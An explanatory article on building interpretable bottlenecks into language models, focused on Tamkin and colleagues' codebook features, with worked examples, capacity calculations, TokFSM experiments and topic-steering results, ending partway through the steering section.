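# Discrete bottlenecks and decomposable representations built into language models

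## What is a built-in bottleneck, and why put one in a language model?

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces that came before it. It computes this prediction using long lists of numbers that people cannot read directly. Most interpretability research tries to decode these numbers after the model has been trained. A smaller line of research instead changes the model so that its internal state, or the text it may use, must pass through a form that people can inspect. The point where this happens is called a bottleneck because only a restricted kind of representation can pass through it. Depending on the design, that may be a few vectors from a fixed list, a weighted sum of fixed word vectors, a few active units, a set of named concepts, or a selected piece of the input.

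### From text to prediction

A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model whose size and vocabulary some of these projects borrow, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard kind step by step. A table with one row per vocabulary token supplies a starting vector for each position in the text, and a stack of layers then updates these vectors. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, and each of its coordinates is called a unit.

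Every layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions: for each token it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, and uses them to mix in material from their vectors. The feed-forward block, also called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (the ReLU function, for instance, turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts it in an equation, the state after layer ℓ is

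h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

This running sum is the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and layers affect one another only through what they add to it and read from it.

After the last layer, a linear map (a matrix) turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. If there were only three candidate tokens, scored 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Because the map is linear, each score is the sum of contributions from every block, apart from the effect of a normalisation step. But a vector that an early layer adds also changes what every later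 layer computes, so the final matrix alone doesn't show the vector's total effect. Some of the designs below are meant to remove this complication.

Loss measures how well a model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averaged over the text, and its unit is the nat. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, and lower is better for both. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) reports a loss of 2.41 on Wikipedia text for an ordinary model with 410 million parameters. This corresponds to a perplexity of about 11.1, so the model's average uncertainty is that of a choice among about eleven equally likely tokens. Adding 0.1 to the loss raises perplexity by about 10.5 per cent, whatever the starting loss. Comparisons between models only make sense on the same test text and with the same vocabulary.

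### Why single units are hard to read

A feature is a property of the text that a model represents, such as "this is a month". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe that units representing a single feature seem to be rare in large language models, and they offer an explanation. In their picture, each feature has its own direction, and a hidden state is the sum of the directions of all features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. A vector with two coordinates has room for only two directions at right angles, but a model can store more features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. One of their small trained networks had five features to fit into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored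 all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

Three features in two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set the three directions at 120 degrees to one another. Say they stand for "month", "French" and "inside a quotation":

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| month | 1 | 0 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 |
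| quotation | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A "month" feature with strength 2 gives the hidden state (2, 0). We read a feature back by multiplying the state by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the results. This gives 2 for "month" and −1 for each of the others. A ReLU sets the two −1s, which are interference, to zero, so recovery is exact. If "month" and "French" are both present with strength 1, the same procedure returns 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right features but at half their strength. If all three are present equally, the directions cancel to (0, 0), and no decoder can distinguish this from a token with none of them. The scheme therefore depends on features seldom coinciding. If each of the three occurs independently on one token in a hundred, two or more coincide on about three tokens in ten thousand, which is rare enough to be tolerable.

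Unit 1 goes up for months and down, by the same amount, for French and for quotations. A reading of −0.5 on this unit alone could therefore mean either French or a quotation, which are unrelated. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of coordinates and presumably far more features.

Mixed units can also arise without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two features at right angles produce mixed units if the pair is rotated by 45 degrees. Nothing about the residual stream favours the unrotated version, because rotating the stream together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. In either case, single units are the wrong thing to interpret.

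### The usual remedy, and a doubt about it

The standard response is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that researchers train on the hidden states of a finished model. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the common form. An encoder turns the hidden state h into a vector z, typically much longer than h and mostly zeros. A decoder rebuilds the hidden state as ĥ = b + Dz, where the columns of D are learned directions and b is a constant vector. Training minimises

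‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z),

that is, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty Ω for having many or large active entries, with λ setting the exchange rate between them. A popular variant simply keeps the k largest entries of z and zeroes the rest. If all goes well, each entry becomes active for one recognisable feature.

Suppose someone searches the autoencoder's entries for the Golden Gate Bridge and finds nothing. The autoencoder may have failed to find the feature, or the model may never have represented the bridge as a distinct pattern (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025, *TopK Language Models*). The autoencoder alone is not enough to tell which. Lamsiyah and colleagues write that it can fail because of the choice of representation to decode, the constraints on the dictionary, the training data or the encoding procedure. Even an inactive entry does not show that the information is absent.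 An entry for months might stay at zero on "May" because a more specialised entry for that one word activates instead.

Autoencoders trained on the same hidden states from different random starting points learn different features, a problem that Takahashi and colleagues also raise. The rebuilt state ĥ never exactly matches the original, so a model that runs on ĥ is not quite the model under study. Most troubling, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), cited by Shi and colleagues, found that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random initial values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has learned the model's own features.

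Building the constraint into the model removes the second network. If a layer may pass on only 64 non-zero numbers, later layers receive those 64 numbers, so there is no reconstruction error. This resolves only part of the doubt, because a model can still spread a concept over several units or carry it through a part of the network that the bottleneck does not cover.

The drawback is that the model has to predict under the constraint. It can also take a lot of memory and computation to run. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* that these demands had kept such models impractical, at least when every layer is meant to have more features than dimensions.

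### The designs

Tamkin and colleagues use codebooks, which replace a block's output with the sum of a few learned vectors, called codes, chosen from a fixed list. They insert the codebooks into an already trained model and then train the whole model further, so a bottleneck can be built in without training a model from scratch. It counts as built in because the model people inspect is the same model that makes the predictions.

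*Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that gives every word several fixed vectors, called sense vectors. The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words in the text, and it uses a transformer only to set the weights.

Sparse activation layers keep the largest numbers in a hidden state and set the others to zero. Takahashi and colleagues keep 64 of the 1,024 or 2,048 numbers in every layer except the last two. Mack and colleagues' ParityTransformer also has sparse states, with many more features than dimensions. It saves memory by fixing the feature directions with an algebraic rule instead of learning them.

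Concept modules split a hidden state into contributions from named concepts, contributions from unnamed learned concepts, and a remainder. The underlying idea is to make a network pass its information through interpretable concepts. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) traces this idea to the concept bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues (2020).

Rationale selection is the oldest method in the group and the only one that restricts the input words rather than the internal states. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), one part of the model (the selector) picks a short piece of the text, and another (the predictor) receives only that piece. If a beer review gives five stars for looks, the selector should pick "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", and the predictor has to predict the rating from those words.

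These models are small. The largest codebook model of 2023 has 410 million parameters, the largest of the original Backpacks has 170 million, and the ParityTransformer, from July 2026, is still at the scale of GPT-2. Any claim about whether their properties hold at the size of today's commercial systems is mostly extrapolation.

### Guarantee, observation, intervention

It is easy to run together several quite different reasons for calling such a model readable.

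Some properties follow from the architecture alone. In a Backpack, a sense vector adds to the scores of possible next tokens in the same proportions in every context, and only its non-negative weight varies. Hewitt and colleagues can therefore multiply a sense vector by the final matrix and list exactly which words it favours. The architecture guarantees this for every input, so no experiment is needed to establish it. The same guarantee holds for an untrained Backpack with random parameters, so it does not show that a sense vector means anything.

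To learn what a code means, researchers have to collect the passages on which it becomes active. In an example from Tamkin and colleagues, if most of the passages contain "candle", "matches" or "lighters", the code probably has to do with fire. Such observations vary a lot in how strong they are as evidence. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a label based on selected examples as weak evidence. They rate a description higher if it predicts when the feature will be active on unseen text, and highest if it also stays accurate on near misses and distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

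An intervention goes further by changing the part while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as the label predicts. If switching on the supposed fire code produces text about fire, the code has a causal effect. Using such edits to direct a model's output is called steering. Steering can succeed even when the explanation of how the model normally reaches its answer is false. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route that had been dormant until the edit. Conversely, removing a part the model normally uses may change nothing because the model has a second path to the same result.

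An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used to reach its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds right but has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction. Testing whether explanations help users does not show whether they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system, even though all of its explanations would be unfaithful. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale that puts faithfulness at the top, one step above a successful intervention. To be faithful,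 an account must predict both the model's internal behavior and its outputs in cases the account was not fitted to.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn designers that "inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." They cite attention weights, which researchers had treated as a ready-made explanation until later work cast doubt on this. They would rather measure how faithful an explanation is, for a given task or range of inputs, than label it faithful or unfaithful. How much a built-in bottleneck explains therefore depends on what it guarantees. In the beer-review system, the predictor cannot use a word that the selector left out. But the selector processes the whole review, and nothing in the architecture explains why it picked those words.

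## How does a codebook turn a layer's output into a few discrete codes?

The models of Tamkin and colleagues replace a block's output with the sum of the codes most similar to it, so later layers never receive the original vector.

### The replacement step

Call the incoming vector a, the activation. The codebook holds C codes, each with as many coordinates as a. The first step is to compute the cosine similarity between a and every code c:

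sim(a, c) = (a · c) / (|a| |c|).

Here a · c is the same multiply-and-add operation used to read a feature back from a hidden state, and |a| is the length of a. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The second step keeps the k codes with the highest similarity, and the third replaces a with their sum.

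Take a = (3, 1), four codes and k = 2:

| Code | a · c | Length of code | Cosine similarity | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0.95 | yes |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 1.41 | 0.89 | yes |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | no |
| (−1, 0) | −3 | 1 | −0.95 | no |

The output is (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1). The code (1, 1) has the largest dot product with a but ranks second, because cosine similarity divides by the code's length.

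This step discards a lot of detail. The activation (6, 2) also becomes (2, 1), since cosine similarity ignores length. So does (1, −2), which points in a quite different direction but still has (1, 0) and (1, 1) as its two most similar codes. Choosing (1, 0) and (−1, 0) would have given a closer sum, (0, 0), but the rule scores each code separately rather than comparing the sums of combinations. With thousands of codes the rule is the same, but the regions that share an output are much smaller.

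A codebook always adds a chosen code to the sum at full length, whereas a sparse autoencoder also gives each active feature a strength. A codebook therefore can't represent mild anger by turning down an anger code. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a model could instead use different codes for different degrees, or activate more codes. The benefit is that a code that is off contributes exactly zero, so it can't carry information in small values that a reader might ignore.

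The example leaves out layer normalisation, a standard rescaling of the vector that the real models apply before the comparison. Tamkin and colleagues found that the normalisation improved accuracy and stability.

### From image compression to language models

Vector quantization, an old technique from signal processing, replaces a vector with an entry from a finite list. In *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) built it into a neural network called the VQ-VAE. An encoder compresses an input such as an image, and a decoder reconstructs it. The list, called a codebook, sits between them, and the decoder receives only the code nearest to each encoder output in straight-line distance. In one experiment, the network reduced a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels to a grid of 32 by 32 codes from a list of 512. Each code takes 9 bits to specify, so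 the image shrank by a factor of about 43, and the reconstructions were only slightly blurrier than the originals.

Tamkin and colleagues choose codes by cosine similarity, whereas a VQ-VAE uses distance, and they add up several codes instead of taking one. The larger change is that they quantize at every layer of a network that predicts text, rather than at a bottleneck between the two halves of an autoencoder.

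An attention block has several heads, each with its own attention weights and output vector. A matrix then projects these outputs into the residual stream. Every head gets its own codebook, placed just before the projection. In a feed-forward (MLP) block, the codebook comes after the whole block, before the output is added to the residual stream. In both cases the codebook restricts what the block can add to the residual stream but leaves the stream itself unchanged. Tamkin and colleagues say they chose this placement because deep networks are easier to train with an intact residual stream.

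Their 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers with 16 heads each, and they trained one version with codebooks on the heads and another with codebooks on the MLP blocks. The first version has 384 codebooks with a default size of 10,000 codes each, or 3.84 million codes in total. Each code has 64 coordinates, so the codes alone add about 246 million parameters, more than half as many as the original model has. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), a later proposal for interpretable models, lists slower inference and poor compatibility with existing software as drawbacks of this kind of addition.

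### Training through a discrete choice

Fine-tuning a pretrained model costs less than training a codebook model from scratch. For the 410-million-parameter model, Tamkin and colleagues took a model from the Pythia series and trained it for another 20,000 steps on Wikipedia articles, adjusting the codes and the model's own parameters together. The quantity they minimise is

L = L_LM + λ · MSE(C(a), sg(a)), with λ = 1.

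L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The second term is a reconstruction loss, the mean squared difference between the codebook's output C(a) and its input a. In the example, the output (2, 1) and the input (3, 1) differ by 1 in the first coordinate and 0 in the second, so the term is 0.5.

The reconstruction loss limits the size of the codes by tying the codebook's output to its input. The selection rule doesn't limit their size because it uses cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on a code's length. Without the loss, codes often grew until training became unstable. The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which means that training treats what is inside it as a constant. The loss can therefore move the codes towards the activations but not the reverse. Tamkin and colleagues found that without this restriction the loss damaged the model's abilities. The VQ-VAE, by contrast,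 has a further "commitment" term that pulls the encoder's outputs towards the codes.

Choosing the codes creates a second difficulty, because training requires computing how a small change in each number would change the loss. A small change in a usually leaves the same k codes on top, so the output stays the same and the computed effect is zero. At the boundary where the selection switches, the output jumps and no derivative exists. The parameters that produce a would therefore learn nothing through the codebook.

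The standard workaround is the straight-through estimator. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The network uses the quantized vector when it computes its prediction, but the training procedure behaves as if the codebook had passed a on unchanged. In a formula, which Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, give for the VQ-VAE, the output is

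a + sg(C(a) − a).

The two a's cancel in the forward pass, leaving C(a). The backward pass treats the bracketed term as a constant, so a receives the same gradient as the output.

Suppose the gradient at the output (2, 1) is (0.4, −0.2), so the loss would fall if the first number went down and the second went up. The estimator copies this gradient to a. In Tamkin and colleagues' version, the chosen codes also receive it. With a step size of 0.1 and no reconstruction term, (1, 0) moves to (0.96, 0.02) and (1, 1) moves to (0.96, 1.02). The other two codes don't change.

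Bengio and his colleagues call this approximation clearly biased. They note that it gets the direction of the correction right for a single layer of units, but is not guaranteed to when the correction passes through more layers. Tamkin and colleagues nevertheless trained networks 24 layers deep with it. In *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick*, Fifty, Junkins and colleagues (2024) point out that the estimator gives every activation in a region the same correction, however far the activation lies from the code. Their alternative rotates the correction by the angle between activation and code. In one image model this raised the share of codes in use from 2 to 27 per cent. They tested it on VQ-VAEs, so whether it would help a language model with hundreds of codebooks is an open question.

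### Which parts of the training matter

Tamkin and colleagues repeated the training with parts of the method left out for three models with codebooks on the attention heads: a one-layer model of children's stories, a four-layer model of an artificial number sequence, and the 24-layer Wikipedia model. The figures are the percentage of generated steps that obey the sequence's rules for the number-sequence model, and the percentage of next tokens predicted correctly for the other two.

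| Model | Full method | Random starting parameters | Model frozen, codes trained | Model frozen, reconstruction loss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, 1 layer | 57.91 | 55.67 | 47.08 | 51.73 |
| Number sequence, 4 layers | 96.39 | 52.35 | 58.48 | 43.44 |
| Wikipedia, 24 layers | 46.16 | 38.53 | 31.22 | 28.35 |

The last column is the most informative because it amounts to fitting codebooks to a finished model and then running the model on them. In the Wikipedia model, accuracy falls from 46 to 28 per cent. A network trained without codebooks evidently doesn't fit into them well, and most of the success comes from letting the network adapt. As Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, this means the codes describe a new network and not the original.

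The column for random starting parameters is harder to interpret. The Pythia model had already trained on a large general collection of text, while a model that starts from random parameters has not. There is no matching run without codebooks, so the gap of almost eight points may have little to do with the codebooks. The first row is also odd, because with the model frozen, training the codes on prediction gave worse predictions than training them on reconstruction alone. This looks more like a failure of optimisation than a limit of the codes, and the team did not tune the settings exhaustively for each variant.

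Some later projects leave the model unchanged and describe it from outside, as sparse autoencoders do. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) learn a codebook on the hidden states of frozen language models. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) also uses learned code vectors as candidate concepts. In its film-review example, the word "entertainment" maps to one vector in a negative review and a different one in a positive review.

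### How much information fits through

The tightness of a codebook has an exact upper limit. Since the output is a sum, the order of the codes makes no difference, and the codebook can send only as many different messages as there are sets of k codes. Picking k codes one after another gives C × (C−1) × … × (C−k+1) sequences. Each set occurs among them in k! different orders, so the number of sets is that product divided by k!, which is "C choose k". A message of n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities, so the capacity in bits is

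log₂ (C choose k), rounded up.

Identifying one code out of 10,000 takes log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits, which rounds up to 14. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ possible sets of eight codes, so specifying one set takes 91 bits, and specifying a set of a hundred codes takes 804. Tamkin and colleagues compare these figures with a hidden state of 1,024 numbers, which takes 16,384 bits at 16 bits per number and 4,096 bits at a coarse 4 bits per number. In a summary of the project, they write that the bottleneck can shrink the information in an activation by a factor of more than 100. Replacing 16,384 bits with eight codes would give a factor of 180.

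For the attention version, though, this is the wrong comparison. A codebook there replaces the output of one head, which has 64 numbers and not 1,024. The same arithmetic for a single head gives:

| What passes | Bits |
|---|---|
| 64 numbers at 16 bits each | 1,024 |
| 64 codes of 10,000 | 555 |
| 64 numbers at 4 bits each | 256 |
| 8 codes of 10,000 | 91 |

With eight codes, the reduction is still severe, at about elevenfold. Tamkin and colleagues also trained a version with 64 codes per head, which can carry more than twice as much information as a head rounded to 4 bits per number. The later comparison of all the designs covers how much accuracy each setting loses.

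In practice, the codes carry less information than the capacity allows. In the four-code example there are six possible pairs, but only four can occur. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are never chosen together. For most activations, (1, 1) is more similar to the activation than at least one of the two is, and for those that point away from (1, 1), such as (−1, −1), the code (−1, 0) is more similar than both. Models also use their codes very unequally. In the children's-story model, a few codes activate extremely often and many hardly at all, a pattern Tamkin and colleagues liken to word frequencies in natural language.

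### Dead codes

Some codes never activate. Tamkin and colleagues counted the codes that did in a version of the number-sequence model with k = 1 and codebooks on both the heads and the MLP blocks. Each codebook had 10,000 codes. Over 10,240 test sequences, the codebook with the most active codes used 3,071, and the first MLP codebook used 11. The low count may not be a fault, because the sequences contain only ten different digits and the first layer may not have much else to distinguish. But with only 11 codes in use, that codebook's effective capacity is about 3.5 bits rather than 14.

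Codes can die because training corrects only the codes that are chosen. If all activations in the earlier example have two positive coordinates, (−1, 0) is never among the two most similar codes, so it never moves and stays unused. A code that starts in a good position can also fall out of use. Lu and colleagues attribute this to drift. Each training step changes the part of the network that produces the activations, so the activations move, but codes not chosen at that step stay where they are. *NSVQ* (2026) adds that the process can reinforce itself. Having fewer live codes widens the gaps between activations and outputs, which makes the straight-through correction less accurate and causes more drift. The problem tends to be worse in large codebooks, according to *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026).

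Engineers have several remedies, such as replacing rarely used codes with activations from the current training batch. Lu and colleagues propose moving the unchosen codes along with the drift, and in their tests on images of faces, nearly all codes stayed in use. However, they point out that methods that use close to 100 per cent of their codes still differ a lot in performance.

Tamkin and colleagues got worse accuracy when they began training with fewer codes than when they began with a codebook much larger than the model ended up using. A large initial codebook may make it more likely that some code starts near each cluster of activations, though they did not test this.

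### Grouped codebooks for MLP layers

Codebooks work less well on MLP blocks than on attention heads, and raising k on MLP blocks brings diminishing returns. Tamkin and colleagues got better results by cutting the MLP output into 16 equal pieces and giving each piece its own codebook. The model selects codes for each piece independently and joins the results end to end.

This is product quantization, which *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) credits to Jégou and colleagues, who developed it for searching large collections of vectors. If each piece has its own list of ten codes, 16 pieces need only 160 short codes to form 10¹⁶ different outputs. A single codebook would need 10¹⁶ full-length codes to match that. The survey *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) calls the method particularly effective for vectors with many dimensions, and an MLP output in the 410-million-parameter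 model has 1,024.

The attention version already splits its output this way, since each of its 16 heads produces 64 numbers and has its own codebook. Grouping does the same for the MLP output. With 64 codes per piece, the grouped MLP codebooks got 48.46 per cent of next tokens correct on Wikipedia text, and the attention codebooks got 48.44 per cent. The ungrouped MLP version with k = 100 reached only 42.47 per cent, so its lower accuracy seems to have come mostly from using one codebook for too large a vector.

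Part of the six-point gain comes from a higher learning rate rather than from grouping. Tamkin and colleagues trained the grouped codebooks at ten times the default rate, and they report that this alone made the grouped model 4 to 5 per cent more accurate. They do not report results for the ungrouped version at the higher rate. Grouping also loosens the bottleneck. Sixteen pieces with 64 codes each make 1,024 active codes per token and layer, as many as the vector has coordinates. Even if the 16 codebooks had only 10,000 codes in total, 625 each, their joint capacity would be about 4,700 bits, almost six times that of the ungrouped version.

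Splitting an MLP output into chunks also makes the model harder to interpret. The boundaries between attention heads are part of how a transformer computes, but cutting an MLP output after every 64th coordinate is arbitrary. A feature whose direction spans all 1,024 coordinates would be split across the 16 codebooks, and no single code would represent it.

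## What do the codes stand for, and can they steer the model?

Nobody has a complete list of the features in an English text, so it is hard to check whether a code means what it seems to mean. Tamkin and colleagues therefore began with an artificial dataset, TokFSM, whose features they knew in advance. The number sequences in the previous section come from this dataset.

### A test with known answers

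TokFSM comes from a finite state machine, a system that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by fixed rules. This machine has 100 states, written 00 to 99. Each state has ten randomly chosen successors, all equally likely. The model receives a run such as 18, 00, 39 as the single digits 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. To predict the next digit, the model has to combine digits into states, work out which states can follow, and turn the answer back into a digit.

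The model is a transformer with four layers and hidden states of 128 numbers. It cannot predict perfectly, because each successor is drawn at random from ten equally likely options. That gives ln 10 = 2.30 nats of uncertainty over two digits, so even the best possible model would have a loss of about 1.15 nats per digit. The share of valid transitions in the sequences the model generates is a more informative measure. Random guessing would produce a valid transition 10 per cent of the time.

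| Codebooks on | k | Codes per codebook | Loss | Next digit correct (%) | Valid transitions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | – | 1.179 | 46.36 | 96.77 |
| heads | 1 | 2,000 | 1.18 | 46.33 | 96.39 |
| heads and MLP blocks | 1 | 10,000 | 1.269 | 45.27 | 63.65 |
| heads and MLP blocks | 4 | 2,000 | 1.204 | 46.04 | 76.32 |
| heads and MLP blocks | 16 | 20,000 | 1.183 | 46.32 | 91.53 |
| heads and MLP blocks | 128 | 20,000 | 1.178 | 46.38 | 95.82 |

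Tamkin and colleagues analysed the model with k = 1 on both attention heads and MLP blocks. This model is the easiest to interpret, since every codebook passes on exactly one code, but it is also the worst at the task. Its next-digit accuracy is only about one percentage point below the ordinary model's, but 36 per cent of its transitions are invalid, compared with 3 per cent for the ordinary model. The findings below therefore describe a model that often makes transitions the machine does not allow.

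The version with codebooks only on the heads performs almost as well as the ordinary model, but it leaves the MLP blocks unrestricted, and they hold most of the information about states. Raising k to 128 also restores nearly all the performance, but the number of active codes then equals the number of dimensions in the hidden state, and a reader would have to interpret all 128 codes at once.

### Codes for states

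Codes in the first MLP block mark single digits, because this block runs in parallel with the first attention block and receives only the current digit. The other three MLP blocks contain two other kinds of code. State codes activate on the second digit of a particular state. For example, code 2543 in the third MLP block activates on the 0 of state 40. State-plus-digit codes activate on a particular digit after a particular state, such as a 5 after state 40. The machine allows 686 such combinations, far more than the 128 numbers in an MLP output, so there cannot be one unit for each combination.

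Tamkin and colleagues tested each state code as a detector for its state. A detector's precision is the share of its activations that are correct, and its recall is the share of the state's occurrences that it catches. For each code, they searched for the single neuron with the highest precision at the same recall. The codes averaged 97.1 per cent precision and the best neurons 70.5 per cent. This is good evidence that the codes separate features that single neurons mix. But single neurons are a weak comparison, because superposition predicts that they will mix features. A classifier that reads all 128 numbers together would have been a harder test.

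Not every code has such a clear meaning. One in the second MLP block activates on the 9 whenever the digits 4, 8 and 9 appear in a row, whether the states are 48 and 90 or 04 and 89. Some attention codes respond to states that share a first digit, such as 51, 52 and 53. These states have nothing else in common, because their successors are random. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that these codes may be an intermediate step in identifying the state, or a leftover with no use. They could find no pattern in other codes.

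### Swapping one state for another

A code could activate reliably on state 40 without affecting the prediction. To rule this out, the team swapped codes while the model ran. When the input reaches state 40, for example, they replace the code for 40 with the code for another state, such as 18, and recompute everything downstream. They then check whether the model predicts successors of 18, even though the input hasn't changed.

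They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions, to measure the gap between the model's prediction and the prediction for the target state. On average over 500 random transitions, swapping the state codes in the MLP blocks shifted the prediction almost entirely to the target. Swapping state-plus-digit codes made it nearly identical to the prediction for the target.

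The swap has to cover several MLP blocks at once. Changing the codes in a single block, or in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect, so the model evidently stores the state in more than one place. Someone who edited one code in one block could wrongly conclude that the code hardly matters.

### Why codes merge in later layers

A code is "pure" if it activates on only one state, or on only one combination of state and digit. Purity is very high in the early layers and declines in later ones, where several states often share a code. States that share a code have much more similar next-digit probabilities than random pairs of states do. Tamkin and colleagues speculate that the later layers shift from identifying the state to predicting the next digit, for which some distinctions between states don't matter.

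The structure of the task makes this plausible. Suppose 59 is the only successor of 40 that begins with 5, and 19 is the only successor of 87 that begins with 1. The next digit must then be 9 after both "40, 5" and "87, 1", so one code can serve for both. Such cases are common, since the machine's 1,000 transitions are spread over 686 combinations of state and digit, and so more than half of the combinations allow only one next digit. The number of codes in use is also consistent with this. The second MLP block uses 1,027 codes, the third uses 943, and the last uses 247, which is too few to give each of the 100 states and 686 combinations its own code.

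A merged code is still readable but needs a new label, since "state 40" would be wrong for a code that in effect means "the next digit is 9". The same MLP block can also hold different kinds of information at different positions, such as a state on its second digit and a state-plus-digit combination on the digit after it. Tamkin and colleagues therefore warn against saying without qualification that a layer stores a given concept.

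### Codes in models of English

The two language models that Tamkin and colleagues examined most closely have codebooks with k = 8 on their attention heads. They are the single-layer children's-story model, which has 21 million parameters, and the 24-layer Wikipedia model. In both, the team looked up the passages on which individual codes activate:

| Model | Apparent meaning | Where the code activates |
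|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | months after a preposition | "August" in "at Toulon in August" |
| Wikipedia | names beginning with B | Bahamas, Boulting, Bockscar |
| Wikipedia | units of area | square miles, square metres |
| Stories | negative emotions | scared, nervous, fearful |
| Stories | fighting | "the" in "fighting over the thread" |

The last example shows why codes can be hard to recognise. The code activates near the fight but not on the word "fighting", so a search for codes that activate on words about fighting could miss it. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores some information at neighbouring tokens and uses attention to retrieve it later.

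Most codes in the single-layer models had a comprehensible meaning, but many in larger models did not. Tamkin and colleagues leave open whether people could find meanings for these with more effort, and they don't report what share of codes is readable. *Self-Ablating Transformers*, the later proposal that criticised the speed of codebook models, also notes that the evidence for their interpretability is mainly qualitative.

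A code may be hard to label because it stands for several features, as the merged codes do, or because its meaning depends on which other codes are active. For example, codes 1 and 2 together could stand for happiness, and codes 1 and 3 for cars. Tamkin and colleagues think the simple selection rule makes elaborate combinations difficult, but they did not test this. They suggest looking for codes that regularly activate together.

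### Codes against neurons, and how the codes were picked

English has no list of states to check against, so the team used regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. They collected codes with simple, readable activation patterns and wrote a regular expression for each. For example, a code that activates on years beginning with 2 gets the pattern "a 2 followed by three more digits". As before, they compared each code's precision with that of the best single neuron at the same recall. The codes' average precision was over 30 per cent higher.

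The order of the steps favours the codes. The team first found codes that looked clean, then wrote patterns to match them, and only then searched for neurons that fit those patterns. A neuron with an equally clean meaning would be left out unless a code shared that meaning. A fairer test would start from a list of concepts chosen without looking at the model, then search for the best code and the best neuron for each.

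Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge a "slight bias" but reply that they searched all 410 million neurons in the network for the best rival. That figure is actually the number of parameters. A transformer of this depth and width has roughly 100,000 feed-forward neurons, compared with 3.84 million codes. The experiment shows that some codes detect a simple pattern better than any single neuron does, but how typical these codes are is unknown. TokFSM provides stronger evidence on this point because its features were fixed before anyone looked at a code.

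### Steering by topic

Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that might control the topic of a text. They selected codes that activate on more than half the tokens of some passage, then read other passages where those codes activate and kept the ones that seemed tied to a topic. During generation, they used one of two methods to switch on the chosen codes at every token, including those in the prompt.

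Since k = 8, each head normally passes on the sum of eight different codes. The "one code" intervention replaces the least similar of the eight with the topic code. If a head has several codes for the topic, the intervention replaces that many. The "all codes" intervention fills all eight places with copies of a single topic code. This intervention is much stronger. It also puts the head in a state that never occurs normally, because the selection rule cannot pick the same code twice.

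The table gives the percentage of generated texts that mention the topic in the Wikipedia model:

| Topic | Unsteered | One code | All codes | Topic codes | Heads affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 | 18 | 4 |
| Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 | 18 | 8 |
| Movie | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 | 12 | 5 |
| Song | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 | 17 | 11 |

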